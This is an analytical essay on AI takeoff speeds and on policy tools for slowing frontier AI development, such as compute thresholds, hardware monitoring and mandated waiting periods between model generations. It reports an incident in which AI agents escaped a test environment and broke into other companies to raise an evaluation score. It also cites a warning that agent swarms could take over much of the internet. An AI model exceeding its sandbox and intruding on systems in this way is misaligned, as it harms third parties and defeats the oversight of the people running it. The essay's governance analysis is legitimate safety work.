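| A leap onto existing hardware | Promising experiments, then perhaps a training run | Usually one laboratory | Months if the leap needs a new training run, days or weeks if it makes an existing model cheaper to run | Security, emergency powers and release rules that are already in place |
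| Research automated on fixed hardware | Faster progress inside a laboratory | Its staff, and any outside evaluators it lets in | Months, and fewer with each generation if progress accelerates | Waiting periods, evaluators inside the company, compute reserved for safety |

When compute limits growth, the warning comes early but is vague. A satellite image of a building site shows roughly how much compute a company will have in two years, not what its models will be able to do. Forecasters have to estimate that from past trends, which works as long as the trends hold. Watching construction also gives no warning if a laboratory moves its existing chips into training.

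Once a laboratory is using an idea that helps more at larger scales, the gain from it grows much as compute does. The laboratory's researchers can plot that gain as training runs get larger, but outsiders see only the growing compute, so they would underestimate what the next data centre will produce. Companies could correct this by telling a regulator how their methods performed at each size they tested. But if an idea had been overlooked while compute grew, its accumulated gain would arrive all at once when a laboratory started using it.

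If an algorithmic leap runs on existing hardware, outsiders may have no time to prepare for it. So the only useful preparations are those that people can finish before they know what the leap will be.

Faster progress from automated research is a warning sign, but it is hard to measure even from inside a company. METR sent evaluators into Anthropic in October 2026, and Newsroom America reports their conclusion that AI might be making the company's progress twice as fast. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the public report had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic said it had removed details that could help other developers catch up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the conclusion.

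Tom Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), took the same assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon do all the research at such companies, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speedup without more compute rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but a bottleneck could still appear later. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration. At two to three times METR's latest rate, going from 27 to 167 hours would take three to five months, and researchers who tested every six months could miss a 10- to 32-fold rise.

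### Does scarce compute buy time for safety?

People who think a shortage of compute helps safety can point first to how visible compute is. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes three useful properties: outsiders can detect large training runs by their infrastructure and power use, governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and anyone with the right records can count the arithmetic performed. Algorithms have none of these properties. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and chip activity. But the cloud companies in those tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a developer who is trying to hide. Power use alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

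Scarcity also means fewer developers, which should make agreement quicker. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. A government would need to persuade or regulate only a handful of companies. These companies can still fail to agree, because each may prefer that everyone slow down but loses ground if it slows down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem.

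Gradual progress also gives researchers weaker systems to learn from. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone. Studying alignment (how to make AI reliably do what its developers intend) on those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal. If that is right, a month of delay is worth much more when models are capable but not yet catastrophic, and a steady takeoff provides more of those months than a leap past that stage.

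An incident in 2026 supports this. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Axios reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman was shaken enough to pause model training. Amodei cites the incident as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down, and warned in September that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. If models had jumped from harmless to that level, developers would not have had a low-damage incident to warn them first.

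One argument against chip scarcity is that safety research also needs chips. H200 rents rose in the autumn of 2026, so a safety group with a fixed grant could buy 30% fewer hours in late November than in early September. A large laboratory is better protected from rising rents, but its safety team competes for chips with paying customers and the laboratory's capabilities researchers. If a shortage slows capabilities by a fifth and safety work by half, less safety work gets done before AI reaches a given level of capability.

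A shortage can also make it harder for outsiders to track the most capable models, because it gives a laboratory more reason to keep its strongest model for its own research. METR publishes time horizons only for public models and warns readers not to treat them as a complete record of the most capable ones. The published trend could therefore stay smooth while unreleased models moved ahead. If a company used a model internally for four months before releasing it, then at METR's doubling time, the company's internal AI would have a time horizon a little over twice as long as that of any model outsiders could test.

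Smooth progress can still be too fast for governments. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a hundredfold in the two years that a law might take. Starting from 27 hours, they would reach about sixteen working months without any sudden jumps. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that technology can speed up while the people who have to respond do not. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. During the Covid pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead.

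The response to OpenAI's incident shows how long agreement takes even among a few companies. Anthropic announced its first limit on using new models for AI research on November 30, 132 days after OpenAI's disclosure. At METR's rate, time horizons would have risen 2.3-fold in that time. The legislation Amodei wants was still an outline at that point.

Hardware scarcity leaves the most time for safety work when a dangerous capability needs hardware that nobody has built yet. It leaves much less when the hardware exists and one company controls it. The extra time is of little use unless safety researchers get enough of the scarce chips.

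### How efficiency gains erode compute thresholds

Many proposed rules apply only to training runs above a certain amount of compute. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Better algorithms weaken such a rule by cutting the compute that a given capability takes. If a dangerous model needs more compute than the threshold today, the rule stops covering it after:

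**years = ln(compute needed today ÷ threshold) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)**

Barnett cites estimates of that yearly gain ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train today, a hundred times the EU threshold. The lower row uses about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which a chip that performs 10^14 FLOP a second could complete in a year.

| Time until someone can train the same model... | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
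|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| On one chip in a year | 11.6 years | 5.5 years | 3.1 years |

The lower row is probably too pessimistic, because scale-dependent gains shrink on small machines. The single chip would take about twenty years at the 1.9-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues' original results imply for small runs. So the kind of innovation that strengthens the largest developers also slows the spread of dangerous training to small ones. But the twenty-year estimate leaves out better data and distillation, which may help small developers more.

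Governments can lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, a rule that starts at 10^25 FLOP would have to cover runs of 10^23 FLOP after two years, and so would apply to many more developers. The AI Act allows changes to its threshold but has no formula for automatic ones. Ansari adds that the EU, like earlier American rules, relies on developers to report their own compute.

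Chips that count their own arithmetic would be harder to cheat, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The total of five and a half to eight years is longer than any of the times in the table's upper row. A regulator could use the counters in existing chips sooner, but owners can access those counters through the chip's software, so the counters would mostly suit companies that want to comply.

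Barnett's plan for restraining AI therefore calls for governments to gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training more efficient, as well as set a threshold. Barnett thinks some limits on research would probably be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. These limits would be hard to enforce, although relatively few people can currently advance the frontier, and inspectors might keep track of those people through regular interviews. Interviews would achieve much less once AI can do the research itself.

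Timing matters because, by Barnett's figures, a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive, and no country could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett rates hidden chips as difficult to recover, but the loss of control from algorithmic progress or a finished dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A government that waits for clear proof of danger may act only after the model has been trained.

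### How quickly followers catch up

Efficiency gains also let other developers match the leader's earlier capabilities. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that cheaper open models have often matched expensive closed ones in less than a year. Whether the gap closes in the long run depends on the measure. If a measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, the leader approaches it first and the follower eventually reaches almost the same score, but on many measures without a maximum, the leader stays ahead forever.

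Both can be true of the same two models. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. Suppose, for example, that two developers start with a 20% error rate. Better software and cheaper chips raise the follower's effective compute 4.5-fold a year. The leader's grows 12-fold because it also spends more each year.

| Year | Leader's error rate | Follower's error rate | Gap | Leader's tasks per mistake | Follower's tasks per mistake |
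|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | None | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 2.9% | 6.3% | 3.3 points | 34 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.5 points | 230 | 51 |
| 15 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 0.6 points | 1,560 | 160 |

The follower is catching up on test scores after year five, but it falls further behind every year in the number of tasks completed per mistake. The two models become nearly interchangeable for work where a person checks each task anyway, but only the leader's is useful when an agent has to do a thousand tasks in a row without a mistake.

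Preparation time depends on whether a danger requires a fixed level of skill. If a model needs a certain level of skill to help someone make a particular weapon, followers' models will reach that level too, and a careful leader gives everyone else only the length of the lag to prepare. A one-year lag is enough time to patch software or stockpile vaccines, but perhaps not to pass a law. If the danger comes from being better than one's opponents, as in some kinds of cyberattack, it stays concentrated in the few companies that can afford the largest models. Governments then have fewer companies to watch, but those companies have more power.

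### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its incident, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI supported the idea, and Altman later said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to build defenses against new capabilities.

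The proposal suits growth limited by compute, where governments would have a year or more of warning in which to finish the tools. It could also help with scale-dependent gains, if the tools included ways to share results from smaller experiments. For a leap or automated research, it works only if governments finish the tools first. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives this as the main reason to support it, arguing that without groundwork, companies and governments will either be unable to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. The proposal's weakness is that the tools take a long time to build. Chips with built-in meters would take five and a half to eight years.

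### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider control of the pace of progress. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then take the lead. If chips accumulated during a pause, progress could also be faster afterwards.

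Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day version, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Anthropic was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

This proposal suits automated research best because it directly slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. If a new generation of AI takes six months and every improvement depends on the newest model, a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens each cycle by a third to a half. The wait would also help after an algorithmic leap by giving evaluators time to test a surprisingly strong model before it starts work on its successor.

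Researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The waits add up over several generations, but each slows research only a little because the older model is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the 60-day wait provides about a third of a year. These figures depend on one takeoff model. The wait should cause a longer delay if new models differed more from their predecessors, as they would after a leap.

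Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers slowing down inadequate and compares AI developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather than drive a little slower. Häggström also supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude will come before AI reaches a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days.

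The time needed for testing is another reason to doubt the 14-day wait. METR says that measuring a time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, and setting up access to a model that isn't public takes extra work. Fourteen days would leave almost no time to agree on the result or act on it. With 60 to 90 days, evaluators could finish a round of tests and still have six to ten weeks to decide what to do. The longer wait would therefore be useful even if it hardly delayed superintelligence, provided that somebody had the authority to extend it if the tests went badly.

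People also disagree about who should have that authority. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) argued that the industry shouldn't police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei's November plan partly answers this, since it calls for legislation and would leave states free to go further in most areas. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei about state laws and keeping companies legally liable for harm, but calls the safety standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". On that view, Anthropic pulls its competitors into a faster race and towards a standard that wouldn't be enough even if they all met it.

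### Preparing before there is a warning

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend work that can start now. They want governments to set up safeguards against extreme concentrations of power, remove rules that needlessly stop officials from using advanced AI, and begin designing institutions for questions such as the rights of digital minds. They also want developers to build AI tools for negotiation and decision-making before the world needs them. They argue against leaving all this to a future superintelligence because some problems will arrive before it does, and others have solutions that are available only early, such as power-sharing agreements that rival countries might sign before they know who will win.

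Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that safety work done too early may target the wrong thing. This objection applies strongly to technical alignment research, which needs models with the relevant behaviour. It applies much less to a legal power to halt a training run, better security for model weights or a government office that already knows how to use AI, because these are useful whatever the next algorithm is. They are also the only preparations in the four-case table that can help an outsider against an algorithmic leap that runs on existing hardware.
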